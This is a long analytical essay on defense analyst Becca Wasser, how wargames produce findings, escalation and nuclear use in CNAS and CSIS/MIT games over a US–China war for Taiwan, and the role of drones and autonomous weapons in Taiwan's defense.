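# Becca Wasser on wargames, AI, autonomy and escalation between the United States and China

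## Becca Wasser's work and how a wargame produces findings

Becca Wasser is a defense analyst who designs and runs wargames, exercises in which people play opposing sides in a conflict and deal with the consequences of their decisions. Much of that work concerns a possible war between the United States and China over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Wasser worked on a series of Taiwan games at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that used them to study escalation, meaning an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. Wasser also comments on drones, autonomous systems and military AI. The two lines of work overlap only to a limited extent, because people made the decisions in the best-documented Taiwan games and CNAS did not design those games to test AI.

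Before joining CNAS, Wasser was a research analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a defense research institute, in Washington and in Manama, Bahrain. She then moved to the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military. She designed and led wargames there for the Department of Defense and the Army, according to CNAS (2020), which announced her appointment as a fellow that June. In the Washington Institute's *Alumni Spotlight* (2025), Wasser credited RAND with "technical depth" and CNAS with a wider view that included industry and foreign partners as well as the armed services.

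At CNAS, Wasser led the Gaming Lab, at first with Chris Dougherty, a former Pentagon strategist, and became deputy director of the Defense Program. She also joined the staff of the commission that Congress appointed to review the 2022 National Defense Strategy, and CNAS credits her with key sections of the commission's report. On 19 August 2025, Wasser (2025) announced on Bluesky that she had "recently joined" Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the financial news company, to lead its defense analysis. In July 2026, CNAS's *U.S. Missile Stockpiles Under Pressure* (2026) listed her as both a member of Bloomberg Economics and an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS.

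### From a question to a report

Wasser defines a game as "a group of people making choices and having to live with the consequences" in an artificial setting. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming program at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, lists similar elements: human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Consequences distinguish a game from a meeting. Dougherty complains in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* that officials often claim to have "wargamed" a problem when they have only held a workshop or seminar on it. Senior players keep telling him they have never before had to make decisions in a game and deal with the results.

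A tabletop exercise (TTX) is similar to a wargame, but players talk through their moves in a scenario, usually under lighter rules. The distinction is loose in practice. CNAS called its *Bad Blood* exercise a TTX, but lists it under operational wargames on its Gaming Lab page, where tabletop exercises are a separate category.

Designing a wargame starts with a question, which determines what the staff must represent in detail and what they can leave out. Appleget, Kline and Burks, writing for the Center for International Maritime Security, distinguish games meant to teach players or give them experience from analytic games, which must deliver findings to a sponsor. The sponsor of *Bad Blood*, for example, was the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The game's question was how the United States could use diplomatic, military and economic tools to deter an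 invasion of Taiwan and, if that failed, defeat it.

The next step is the scenario, the story that leads to the players' first decision. In CNAS's *Bad Blood TTX*, a political crisis in 2027 leads Beijing to demand immediate talks on unification. Taipei refuses, China mobilizes, and play begins just before the invasion. CNAS stressed that it chose 2027 to give both sides realistic forces, not to predict an attack.

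The staff then need players. Wasser and Dougherty discussed how they find them in *Like Your Brain Has Just Gone to the Gym* (December 2020), an Army War College podcast interview with Ken Gilliam, an Army colonel. Wasser argued that people with different experience see an issue differently from those who have absorbed the usual views of policy circles and the Defense Department. Wasser described finding such people by asking for recommendations, cold-calling offices and watching for new names in print, and then bringing newcomers back until they feel at ease in a game. Besides being fairer, recruiting them helps the analysis. If every player had the same training, an analyst who sees them agree on a move may learn more about the training than about the war.

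Wasser also described what wargamers call "fighting the scenario", when players dispute the premises instead of playing within them. She said the Gaming Lab met more of this than usual because it deliberately picked unfamiliar scenarios. Its games were all unclassified, and the staff used that freedom to push people who were used to "canonical scenarios" toward other possible futures. Wasser found the resistance "pretty easy to overcome", but others have had a harder time. Dougherty's essay quotes a Naval War College team whose players grew visibly uncomfortable and argued when parts of a 2019 game did not match their experience, even when experts in the room vouched for the scenario. The resistant players went on to overlook resources that would have helped them. Dougherty thinks such resistance is informative, since a premise that unsettles a player may well unsettle a commander. It also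 makes the moves harder to interpret, because a team may leave an option untried either because it is bad or because they do not accept the premises that make it good.

The Blue team acts for the United States and its partners, and the Red team acts for China. In *Bad Blood*, Blue's players set an overall diplomatic approach and chose from three military and economic strategies, with CNAS specialists advising. A fixed set of options keeps a short exercise moving, but nobody can learn from it whether Blue would have come up with something else. Specialists usually play Red, as Wasser did in the televised Taiwan game of 2022, for which CNAS cast Red's players as members of China's Central Military Commission. Red's moves therefore reflect how such specialists expect Beijing to behave, which may differ from how it would behave.

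Players do not always try the approach that a game was designed to explore. Dougherty told Gilliam that he had built games around a new way of fighting, but the players began by suppressing enemy air defenses and then launched a step-by-step campaign, much as American forces had done in the Gulf War. He admitted that he was tempted to force them to use the new approach, but saw that this would bias the result.

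After each round, the game's staff, or "white cell", decide the results of the moves. Most of a game's hidden assumptions are in this step, called adjudication. In *Bad Blood* the staff used several deterministic models for combat, which always return the same result for the same inputs, and a simple stochastic model, which includes chance, for economic coercion. Deterministic models rule out luck as an explanation for a combat result, but the result can still come from a wrong assumption about missile accuracy. The Gaming Lab's own rules for operational games are, in Dougherty's words, "eminently flexible". If a player objects to the way the staff represent a weapon, they talk it over and usually change it. Dougherty conceded that online games made adjudication harder to follow. The staff worked from slides that listed each team's moves, and now and then a move was missing because a file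 had failed to transfer.

A closing discussion, called the "hot wash", follows the last move. Wasser recalled one at which a senior analyst said, "I feel like my brain has just gone to the gym," and she took the remark as a sign that the game had worked. Such enthusiasm is a sign that the player learned something, but it can't establish whether the game portrayed the war accurately.

Finally, the staff write the report and choose what to include. Gordon (2023), in *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*, quotes Wasser calling wargaming "a human-centric tool of analysis" in which one participant's lessons differ from another's. Dougherty wants reports to tell better stories. Instead of reporting that logistics were an issue for Blue, he would write that a frustrated Blue commander saw logistics hobble the offensive. Policymakers will remember the commander, but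 both versions rest on the same evidence, and Dougherty himself warns against overselling that evidence.

Reports on Taiwan games repeatedly use the terms *inadvertent escalation* and *crisis stability*. Inadvertent escalation is escalation caused by a deliberate act that one side did not expect the other to see as crossing a threshold. For example, Blue fires missiles at a Chinese port only to thin out the invasion fleet, but Red sees an attack on its homeland that warrants striking American soil. Crisis stability is how little pressure each side in a crisis feels to strike first. It is low when, for instance, each side could destroy the other's aircraft on the ground, because the side that waits may lose its own.

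### What one game can and cannot show

A single game can show that informed people could get from a stated starting point to a particular outcome through a series of choices that each seemed sensible to them. It can also bring out a dilemma that a briefing paper would blur, because the players have to choose. Games are also unusually good at catching misreadings, because the staff can ask Blue what it meant by a signal and Red how it understood that signal, all on the same afternoon. Historians of real crises often wait decades to learn how the other side understood a signal.

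A single game cannot yield a probability. Suppose that nuclear threats would occur in one game out of ten if CNAS could replay the same scenario indefinitely. A team that played once would have a one-in-ten chance of seeing them, and if it did, its record would not show whether they occur in one game out of ten or nine out of ten. A few repetitions help only a little, because an outcome that occurs in half of all games has a one-in-eight chance of occurring in all three games of a three-game series. Even a long series would give the frequency of an outcome among these players under these rules, not its frequency in the world. China Focus' *Wargaming Taiwan* makes the point that wargames are not predictive models and that much of their value comes from the playing. CNAS has been careful about this in places. Its *Avoiding the Brink* (2023), which rests on two tabletop exercises about nuclear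 escalation, calls its results "tentative insights".

A single game also cannot isolate the effect of a technology. If Blue has drones in the only run, nobody can say what would have happened without them. An analyst needs runs with and without the drones that are otherwise as similar as possible. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, came closer to this design. For the CSIS report that The Republic of Agora (2023) republished, researchers ran an invasion game 24 times under the same rules, keeping their base assumptions in three runs and changing some of them in the other 21. For the later study behind CSIS's *Report Launch*, they ran a blockade game 26 times and again varied chosen factors. These comparisons are still rough, since the players differ and learn, but they help analysts identify what made a difference. CNAS's Taiwan exercises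 were mostly one-off events or very short series.

Ed McGrady, a veteran game designer at CNAS, accepts much of this criticism but still defends wargames. Dougherty quotes him describing them as "unrepeatable, chaotic, vague, and messy events" that produce "dirty" data, and adding that the same is true of wars, which people still try to learn from. This is a fair defense of learning from single cases, but it gives less support to any particular finding, because the events of a game, unlike those of a real war, depend on rules that somebody wrote.

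Timothy Heath, a researcher at RAND, raises a problem that repeating a game would not solve. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Heath (2023) separates military questions, which depend mainly on facts about forces, from political ones, such as whether to start, widen or end a war. To answer a political question realistically, a player needs all the incentives a leader would face, including those from the economy, domestic politics and allies. Heath argues that designers usually add a Taiwan crisis to today's world, so players make wartime decisions with the incentives that currently keep countries at peace. He would instead base scenarios on the history of countries that did go to war, in which hostility had grown for years and other states joined in.

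The opening of *Bad Blood* fits the pattern that Heath criticizes. A game that begins on the eve of an invasion is also little help in judging whether anything could have deterred it, since the designers have already decided that deterrence is failing. The Gaming Lab had recognized part of the problem. In the 2020 interview, Dougherty described plans for a game with American and Taiwanese players that would include people with diplomatic and treasury backgrounds as well as defense officials. These players would have a wider range of incentives, but not those of two countries that have come to regard each other as enemies. Heath's argument seems to me strongest against claims about when leaders would choose to escalate, and weaker against claims that a given signal is easy to misread.

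In Gordon's article, Wasser advised the Pentagon not to rely on wargames alone to argue for a weapon or a concept, and to pair their results with additional research. The Gaming Lab partly addressed this with modeling and simulation. Dougherty said that the lab ran simulations after many of its games to check that an insight wasn't just the result of luck or a player's random choice. Analysts from a company called Group W ran the simulations, and they also helped design and run the games so that they knew which issues mattered. Because they helped build the games, they are not fully independent judges of them. Simulation can also test only some of the findings. It can replay a missile salvo a thousand times to see whether Blue was lucky, but it can't test in a comparable way whether a Chinese leader would have ordered the salvo.

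Dougherty told Gilliam that modern warfare was already difficult to fit into a playable game, partly because forces now also fight in cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, and that AI and more autonomous uncrewed systems would probably make it harder. Wasser did not make this point in the interview. Players need a model of war that is simple enough to keep in mind but complex enough to resemble the real thing. A designer who solves this with a short rule, such as one that says AI lets Blue act sooner each turn, has decided what AI does before play begins, though the way players respond to the faster decisions may still be revealing.

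## How players escalated in the Taiwan exercises

CNAS's best-known Taiwan game is the one it ran with NBC's *Meet the Press*, which broadcast it in May 2022. Over three rounds, the teams escalated from an invasion of Taiwan to strikes on two American states and a nuclear detonation over the Pacific. CNAS and other organizations have since run exercises that partly overlap with this one, and their players did not always escalate at the same points or for the same reasons.

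### The 2022 game, move by move

CNAS set the game in 2027. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In CNAS-Led Taiwan Wargame, No Air Superiority, No Quick Win*, China invades because a new government in Taipei wants to declare permanent independence. Michèle Flournoy, who chaired the CNAS board, led a Blue team of US defense officials. CNAS lists Dougherty, the retired Air Force general Mike Holmes and two members of Congress among the players. Joel Wuthnow of the National Defense University led Red, and Wasser played on his team. Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the CNAS Defense Program, ran the white cell.

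Pettyjohn, Wasser and Dougherty then wrote CNAS's report on the game, *Dangerous Straits* (2022). Between them they had seen it from the Red team, the Blue team and the white cell, so they knew what each team had meant by its moves, but they were also partly reporting on their own decisions.

The teams' aims partly explain why each ended up striking the other's homeland. In CNAS's *Wargame offers lessons for Defense Department* (2022), Blue's task is to protect the US homeland and defend Taiwan, while Red's is to unify Taiwan with China by force and protect China's leaders and territory.

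Red first had to decide whether to attack American forces. The United States might stay out of the war if Red held back, but striking first would give the invasion a better chance, though it would probably make the war longer. While seizing Taiwan's outer islands, Red attacked US bases in Japan, Guam and the Mariana Islands to slow the American response. Wuthnow said Red expected Japan to support the United States whatever happened, so it made sense to hit the bases early, when that was still relatively easy. Flournoy, on Blue, called the attacks a strategic blunder because they practically guaranteed that Japan, Australia and others would join the war. Several Blue analysts added that direct strikes would harden American resolve.

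Outside experts disagreed about whether Beijing would open a war this way. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who had planned for Taiwan's defense, told the magazine that Red's early aggression was "unrealistic". Clinton Hinote, then a deputy chief of staff of the Air Force, thought the game had shown a real incentive, and compared it to Japan's in December 1941. The disagreement matters because Blue would have had less reason to hit Chinese territory if Red had left Guam alone.

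Blue attacked the invasion fleet at sea and in port. Holmes said Blue targeted the fleet's main ships to weaken its air defenses, and the magazine reported that Blue did not attack targets far inland. Blue saw these as limited strikes on the invasion force. But the ports were on the Chinese mainland, which Red had to protect. CNAS concluded that both countries had crossed red lines.

Red later hit Australian air bases and fuel depots that US forces were using, then struck bases in Hawaii and Alaska. Since Blue had already attacked Chinese soil, Red could regard strikes on bases on American soil as a response in kind. From Blue's perspective the attacks were hardly equivalent, because Blue had hit the ports from which an invasion was sailing, while Red had extended the war to two states thousands of miles from Taiwan.

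Geography makes this mismatch likely to recur. Pettyjohn and Hannah Dennis explain in CNAS's *Avoiding the Brink* that most of China's important military targets, apart from the invasion force, are on the mainland. American forces are spread across the sea, allied countries, Guam, Hawaii, Alaska and the continental United States. Red can therefore escalate in small steps, but once Blue has attacked the fleet at sea, the next important targets are on the Chinese mainland.

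By the later rounds, Red's troops were ashore but advancing slowly, and the team was growing frustrated. It then set off a nuclear weapon to show that it could reach the United States. The magazine called this a "nuclear test" over the Eastern Pacific. *Confronting Armageddon* (Mark Cancian and colleagues, 2024), a later study of nuclear escalation over Taiwan, places the detonation near Hawaii and describes it as a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst high in the atmosphere that disrupts electronics without blasting anything on the ground.

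Pettyjohn said that Blue "didn't really believe" Red would go nuclear, and that its players seemed to think Red was bluffing. They had reason to, since China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first and has a much smaller arsenal than the United States. Blue players doubted Red's threats on the same grounds in the two exercises behind *Avoiding the Brink*. Once Blue had discounted its threats, Red had to either drop the matter or do something harder to ignore, and it chose the latter.

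The game ended before Blue had to decide whether to retaliate, negotiate or carry on as before. The magazine reported that the detonation did not weaken Blue's efforts. At that point Red held much of northern Taiwan, including Taipei, but had suffered heavy losses in ships and aircraft. Neither side controlled the air. Wasser said that no one felt they had won or lost, which suggested to her that a real war could be long.

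Days after the broadcast, Pettyjohn and Wasser argued in Foreign Affairs' *A Fight Over Taiwan Could Go Nuclear* (2022) that a war between China and the United States "could very well go nuclear". Their case rests more on an argument about Chinese politics than on a single run of the game, though they presented the risk as something the game had demonstrated. A failed invasion might damage the Communist Party's legitimacy so badly that the party would accept large risks to avoid failing. Nuclear weapons might then look like the most effective way to keep the United States out.

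### The exercise for Congress

On 19 April 2023 CNAS ran the *Bad Blood* exercise for the House select committee on China. The members of Congress all played Blue, as members of the National Security Council advising the president. Two CNAS specialists played Red, one of them Wasser, who represented the Chinese leadership. The players had time for only two moves, each covering three days of war.

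Blue spread its air, ground and undersea forces around the region and used bombers from distant bases against the invasion fleet. It also imposed sanctions on several Chinese state-owned banks. Red opened with massive air and missile strikes on Taiwan and on US bases, and began landing troops. It sold off its US government bonds and banned exports of consumer electronics to the United States. In the second move, it extended the ban to older types of computer chips and to chemicals used in weapons. By the end, Red had landed around 50,000 troops but lost more than 40,000 in the landings and the ground fighting. It had also lost over 100 surface ships and 150 aircraft. Blue had lost over 90 aircraft, and neither team could declare victory.

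*Bad Blood* (Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick, 2023), a statement to the committee, drew three lessons. First, the United States would run out of its preferred missiles early. Blue used up its long-range anti-ship missiles in three days, and its long-range missiles for land targets would have lasted ten to fourteen days. Second, bombers and submarines give the United States an unusual advantage, because submarines are hard to find and bombers can fly from bases beyond the reach of most Chinese missiles. Third, American forces should disperse across many well-defended bases.

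The missile lesson is the best supported of the three, since it comes largely from comparing stockpiles with rates of fire, and other exercises and analyses support it. The lesson about bases depends more on how the exercise was set up. Pettyjohn and colleagues acknowledge that the designers gave Blue munitions, base defenses and a network of bases that the Pentagon had not yet paid for. The exercise shows how useful these would be if they worked as modeled, but it did not test whether they would.

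The exercise also did not test nuclear escalation. The statement describes no nuclear threat or strike by either team, though Red attacked more than ten bases and Blue hit Chinese military targets beyond the fleet. Six days may have been too short. The writers also drew no firm conclusions about economic warfare or a long war, which they thought needed more research.

### When Red teams used nuclear weapons

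CNAS examined nuclear escalation more directly in two studies that Wasser did not write. For *Avoiding the Brink* (2023), Pettyjohn and Dennis ran two tabletop exercises in the summer of 2022 and tried to vary only China's nuclear arsenal between them. Red had about 700 warheads in the first exercise, set in 2027, and over 1,000 in the second, set in 2030. Both Red teams made nuclear threats at the start to keep the United States out, but neither saw much reason to carry them out early, when conventional missiles were enough. In one exercise, Red later fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at Guam in response to Blue's attacks on the mainland.

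CNAS found that neither team believed the other's nuclear threats. Blue trusted in America's larger arsenal. Red considered a limited nuclear strike because it doubted that Blue would respond with one. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report*, Pettyjohn and Dennis described Blue's players as "stuck in a Cold War mindset". Such disbelief is dangerous because each side can feel safe taking a step that the other considers intolerable.

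According to Mark Cancian and colleagues, the strike on Guam came in the exercise set in 2030, when Red had the larger arsenal. CNAS ran only one exercise with each arsenal, which is too few to tell whether the extra warheads led to the strike.

The second study, CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024), by Andrew Metrick, Philip Sheers and Pettyjohn, covers a war that has lasted into its second month. China was slightly ahead in one exercise and slightly behind in the other. In both, CNAS scripted a Chinese nuclear strike on several American military targets at the end of the first move, and the teams then played freely for two or three turns. The exercises therefore show how players responded to a first strike, not whether a Red team would choose to launch one. Players disagreed sharply about how to retaliate. CNAS concluded that the two sides might keep exchanging limited nuclear strikes without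 necessarily escalating to general nuclear war.

The authors also argue that a long war makes nuclear weapons more attractive because conventional missiles run out and a few nuclear weapons can replace many of them. That is plausible, but it comes from their reasoning about the scenario and from other research, since no Red player made the initial choice to use nuclear weapons.

These findings can be checked against a larger set of games. CSIS and researchers at MIT ran a nuclear version of their Taiwan game 15 times, with 85 participants. They varied which mainland targets Blue could strike (none, only clearly non-nuclear ones, or any) and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons. The players acted as military commanders who could recommend nuclear use but not order it. The staff played the national leaders and approved every request, without telling the players that they would, because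 they wanted to study as many cases of nuclear use as possible. This makes the games informative about why commanders might ask for nuclear weapons and what might follow, but Mark Cancian and colleagues stress that it also makes the frequency of nuclear use meaningless as a forecast.

In 12 of the 15 games, China's invasion force came close to defeat, usually between the third and fifth weeks, as Blue sank the ships that supplied it. Seven Red teams recommended nuclear use as a gamble because they feared that defeat could bring down the Communist Party. This fits the argument that Pettyjohn and Wasser made in *Foreign Affairs*, though the timing is different. In the 2022 game, Red was frustrated by slow progress, whereas most of these teams turned to nuclear weapons because they thought they were about to lose.

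One Blue team also struck first, after wrongly concluding that it was losing. Its early losses had shaken it, though they were typical. In most games the United States and Japan lost about 270 aircraft and 20 ships in the first week and later recovered. This team fired more than a thousand warheads at China's nuclear forces and related targets, failed to destroy them all, and suffered several million civilian casualties in the exchange that followed. A clearer signal from Red would not have corrected the team's mistake about the state of the war.

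Three of the 15 games give some indication of how Blue might have responded to the detonation near Hawaii. In two, Red opened with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) attack. One Blue team responded with its own HEMP attack, the other did nothing, and both wars continued with conventional weapons. In the third, Red used a HEMP when its invasion was failing, and Blue responded with conventional missile strikes on Chinese command centers. None of these HEMP attacks led directly to a nuclear exchange, but three cases are too few to show that a nuclear demonstration is safe.

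The outcome of heavier nuclear attacks depended a good deal on Blue's choice of targets. Three Blue teams struck cities or military targets within them, and all three games ended in a general nuclear exchange. One team used fewer than ten weapons on Chinese troops in Taiwan, and the war ended with a return to roughly the prewar situation. That game gives some support to the claim in *Over the Brink* that nuclear war can stay limited, but it is a single case.

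The CSIS and MIT games differ most clearly from CNAS's on the effect of strikes on the Chinese mainland. In *Avoiding the Brink*, such strikes led Red to use a nuclear weapon against Guam. In the CSIS and MIT games, no Red team seriously considered nuclear use in response to them, though Red often cited them to justify conventional attacks on Japan. When the rules barred Blue from striking the mainland, Red sometimes spared Guam or Japan in return. No Red team in the CSIS and MIT series used a nuclear weapon on Guam. Most of those that used nuclear weapons targeted Taiwanese ground forces, expecting a larger military benefit and less risk of American retaliation.

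The players' roles may account for part of this. The CSIS and MIT teams were told to judge nuclear weapons by their military usefulness and leave politics to their superiors. A player acting as a national leader has more reason to treat an attack on the homeland as a political challenge that requires a response. Mark Cancian and colleagues cite their result as a reason for American planners to accept more risk in striking the mainland. I think that goes further than the games justify, because they left out most of the political pressures that make such strikes dangerous.

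The games may also understate the risk of inadvertent escalation. Foreign Policy (2025) describes a common fear that Beijing could mistake attacks on missiles that carry either conventional or nuclear warheads for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. In several of the 15 games, Blue did sink submarines carrying nuclear missiles, destroy nuclear warheads or hit shared command centers. Red never responded with nuclear weapons, because it judged that it could still retaliate. But Red's players could see their remaining weapons on a board, whereas real commanders with damaged communications might not know what they had left.

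The games did not support the idea that missile shortages lead to nuclear use. Blue ran out of its best anti-ship missiles within days, yet no team on either side turned to nuclear weapons as a substitute. *Over the Brink* covers a later stage of the war, when shortages could be worse, so both studies may be right.

The studies agree more closely about American nuclear superiority. In *Avoiding the Brink*, Blue expected its larger arsenal to deter Red, but Red still considered a limited strike. Matthew Cancian (2025), in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, reports that the Red teams in the 15 games knew about the American advantage and went ahead because they were confident that some of their nuclear weapons would survive. He concludes that the United States does not need a larger or more varied arsenal, but CNAS recommended in *Over the Brink* that Washington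 consider a small number of nuclear anti-ship weapons. Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, in *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, put more weight on diplomacy, especially on offering Beijing a way to stop fighting without humiliation.

The CSIS and MIT games are a more independent check on CNAS than its own later studies, because Pettyjohn co-wrote all four CNAS reports. Guam still features in newer exercises. In one that the Heritage Foundation (2026) described, Red feared a US nuclear strike on its troops in Taiwan, threatened to strike Guam, and warned American allies that hosting nuclear-capable US forces would make them targets.

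### The absence of AI

AI and autonomous weapons play no visible part in any of these escalation sequences. Holmes said the 2022 game was not designed to test individual weapons. When the magazine asked him about the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and weapons across the armed services, he said the players had discussed protecting command and control but had not focused on particular systems. The summary of *Dangerous Straits* does not mention AI. Its closest reference is a recommendation that Taiwan buy "attritable" equipment, which is cheap enough to lose and can include drones.

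In the House exercise, Blue used cyberattacks to disrupt Chinese targeting, but the statement to Congress does not mention AI in its account of play or recommendations. CNAS's summaries of *Avoiding the Brink* and *Over the Brink* deal with arsenals, targets, munitions and allies. The CSIS and MIT researchers tested nine hypotheses about what drives nuclear first use, none of which concerned AI or the speed of decisions. A turn in their game covered three and a half days, and a move in the House exercise covered three days, so neither could show what happens when software lets one side act a few hours sooner.

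## Drones and autonomy in a war over Taiwan

Pettyjohn, Dennis and Molly Campbell ran a separate tabletop exercise for CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) on what uncrewed aircraft and boats might do in a war over Taiwan. How useful and dangerous these weapons are depends a good deal on how much they do on their own.

### From remote control to choosing targets

A person flies a remotely piloted drone by radio, watches through its camera and decides what to hit. Most drones in Ukraine worked this way when Pettyjohn, Dennis and Campbell wrote. They expected most drones the United States develops to be remotely piloted or semiautonomous, so they urged the Pentagon to train many more pilots.

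A drone with terminal guidance needs a human pilot to choose its target and fly it most of the way. The pilot finds a landing craft and marks it, and software steers the drone through the last stretch even if the radio link fails.

Some weapons select their own targets. Operators send the weapon to an area with a description of what to attack, and its software determines whether a particular ship matches. An analyst quoted in *Study*, a Maritime Executive article on the CNAS findings, proposed this for long-range "kamikaze" drones, which destroy themselves in the attack. The analyst argued that a ship has a fairly distinct signature, so the drones could "make the decision on their own to go in and hit it".

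The CNAS study likewise recommends kamikaze drones with "relatively simple autonomy" for attacking the invasion fleet. Recognizing a destroyer may be fairly simple, but China also plans to carry troops and supplies in requisitioned civilian ships, and a ferry carrying soldiers looks much like any other ferry.

*The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, published in 2025 by Harvard's Belfer Center, defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that can carry out missions without human intervention once someone has activated it. The center expects such weapons to interpret intent, set priorities and apply the rules of engagement, and it judged that they were at least five years from being ready to defend Taiwan. CNAS's call for simple ship-hunting drones is consistent with that estimate, because a drone can recognize a ship without doing most of these things. Two of the obstacles the center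 lists, battery power and the scarcity of real data on Chinese forces, would remain even if AI models improved quickly.

Militaries want more autonomy largely because of jamming. A pilot needs a radio link to see and steer, and many drones need satellite signals to navigate. Jammers drown out these signals with noise, and spoofers send false ones. According to the Belfer Center, such measures had made drones less effective in Ukraine since the late summer of 2024, and Ukrainian forces had gone back to steering some of theirs by wire. A wire can't be jammed, but its length limits the drone's range. The main alternative over the distances of the western Pacific is to let the drone do more by itself. Autonomy won't protect it from China's anti-aircraft guns or directed-energy weapons, which the center also expects to limit American drones.

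A broken link also stops a commander from calling the weapon back. If Washington and Beijing agreed to a pause, an aerial drone out of contact would soon run out of fuel, but an undersea one could stay dangerous for much longer. The weapon would also have to apply the law of armed conflict on its own. The Belfer Center thinks that the AI models this would require are too complex to explain their choices in words, and advises the Pentagon to put accuracy and traceability first.

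### The drone exercise

The tabletop exercise was one of three parts of the CNAS study. Pettyjohn, Dennis and Campbell also compiled a dataset of military drone transfers from 1995 to 2023 and examined the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They used the exercise to develop new ways of employing drones, so it was closer to a structured search for ideas than a test.

The authors then set out notional concepts for each military, most of which aim to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it and checking the damage. In the wars they studied, drones helped most when they found targets for artillery or other drones. An earlier RAND report applied the same idea to Taiwan, with hundreds of cheap networked drones guiding American missiles toward the invasion fleet.

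China could use its large and varied drone fleet to find and attack American and Taiwanese forces. Pettyjohn told Wired that China had built cheaper versions of the large American drones (Keller 2024, *The Pentagon Is Planning a Drone ‘Hellscape’ to Defend Taiwan*). She said the many small drones it could launch from the mainland might be more worrying.

The United States would need many "good enough" long-range drones and a few stealthy ones to watch heavily defended areas and send target locations to distant missile launchers. Short-range weapons would be more useful to Taiwan, whose troops could fly small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a camera feed, into landing forces. The authors recommend adding autonomous terminal guidance to these drones so that they still work when jammed. They also recommend that Taiwan buy drone boats and undersea drones, because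 Ukraine used drone boats alongside anti-ship missiles to deny Russia control of parts of the Black Sea.

When it announced the study, CNAS (2024) linked the main finding about geography to the exercise. American drones would have to come from far away. In *US Needs Longer-Range Drones for Potential China-Taiwan Conflict* (Saballa, 2024), Pettyjohn describes the United States as playing an "away game". Even bases in the northern Philippines would be 400 miles from the fighting, according to The Maritime Executive. Range and endurance make drones more expensive, and so harder to buy in numbers large enough to absorb heavy losses. The Global Hawk surveillance drone, an extreme case, costs roughly $130 million, according to Michigan Public (2026).

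One remedy is to store short- and medium-range American drones on Taiwan before a war, since delivering them under fire would be dangerous and would tie up scarce transport. The authors recommend considering this but warn that its military benefit should be weighed against the "geostrategic risk". Washington would have to send the drones in peacetime, and Beijing might treat the arrival of American weapons on the island as a provocation.

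Pettyjohn, Dennis and Campbell concluded that in 2024 China was better placed to use drones in an invasion than the United States or Taiwan was to use them in defense. They expected drones to matter a great deal but not to win the war alone. They also took a warning from Ukraine's experience, in which Ukraine kept inventing new drone tactics but Russia adapted and outproduced it.

Wasser moderated the launch panel on 27 June 2024, with Pettyjohn, Andrew Metrick and Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. CNAS's announced questions covered the roles drones would play, the types America might need, how forces would use them and how to counter an enemy's, but none was specifically about autonomy or escalation. The same day, DiNardo (2024), in *Former deputy defense secretary talks Replicator concerns*, reported that Work praised Replicator, the Pentagon's program to field thousands of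 cheap autonomous systems, but had concerns about it, including its funding.

### The "hellscape" proposal

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Uncrewed weapons would hold up the invasion while other forces moved into place. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) argues that the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States. Taiwan can launch small, cheap drones from its own territory, and it needs a defense that would work even if the United States stayed out.

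Their plan has four layers. In the first, from about 80 to 40 kilometers offshore, long-range aerial, surface and undersea drones damage ships and make them use up their defensive missiles. In the second, from 40 to 5 kilometers, sea mines slow the landing craft and force them into channels where one-way attack drones can hit them. The last two layers cover the final 5 kilometers and the beaches, where short-range drones attack ships within sight. Air defenses, including drones that intercept other drones, keep China from controlling the sky.

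The plan exploits China's limited capacity to land troops at once. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite one estimate that the Chinese navy's amphibious ships can land about 19,000 troops in one trip. The Allies landed more than 156,000 on the first day of the Normandy landings. China's ships would have to cross many times, so sinking one early would also reduce every later wave.

Pettyjohn and Campbell expect an invasion to begin with attacks on Taiwan's satellites, networks and navigation signals, so the defenders' drones must work despite heavy jamming. That doesn't necessarily require every drone to choose its own targets, because a pilot on the beach has only a short radio link to protect. A drone 80 kilometers out probably needs more autonomy.

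The authors call their plan a starting concept that Taiwan should test and refine. Production is one obstacle, because Taiwan's manufacturers pay more to avoid Chinese parts. CNAS's *Drones and Deterrence* had warned in late 2025 that neither Taiwan nor the United States could yet make drones at scale. Training is another obstacle, and the authors propose regular "Drone Labs" where soldiers, conscripts and engineers try out tactics together. They thank Wasser, among others, for comments on the draft, but this doesn't show whether she agreed with it.

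The plan could lower the risk of escalation because it calls for destroying the fleet near Taiwan, and so doesn't depend on strikes against Chinese ports like those that preceded Red's attacks on Hawaii and Alaska in the 2022 game. But if the plan worked, it could also raise the risk by leaving Beijing with a failed invasion. Most of the Red teams that turned to nuclear weapons in the CSIS and MIT games did so in that situation. Pettyjohn and Campbell hope that the prospect of failure would deter Beijing from invading at all.

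### Wasser on cheap drones

Wasser's public case for drones is mainly about cost. In September 2025, Wasser wrote on Bluesky that drones had "rewritten the economics of war" by pitting cheap, plentiful threats against expensive, limited defenses. If a defender fires a million-dollar interceptor at each $50,000 drone, the attacker can lose every drone and still spend less than the defender. Wasser thought it imperative to change this ratio, but warned that doing so would also be expensive.

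On 3 December 2025 the US military announced a squadron of small attack drones in the Middle East. Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025) reported that their American manufacturer had reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed-136. Wasser shared Bloomberg's story that day and wrote that the United States could no longer count on costly, sophisticated weapons to win a fight. She said it also had to adopt cheap systems, such as reusable drones, "or accept losing."

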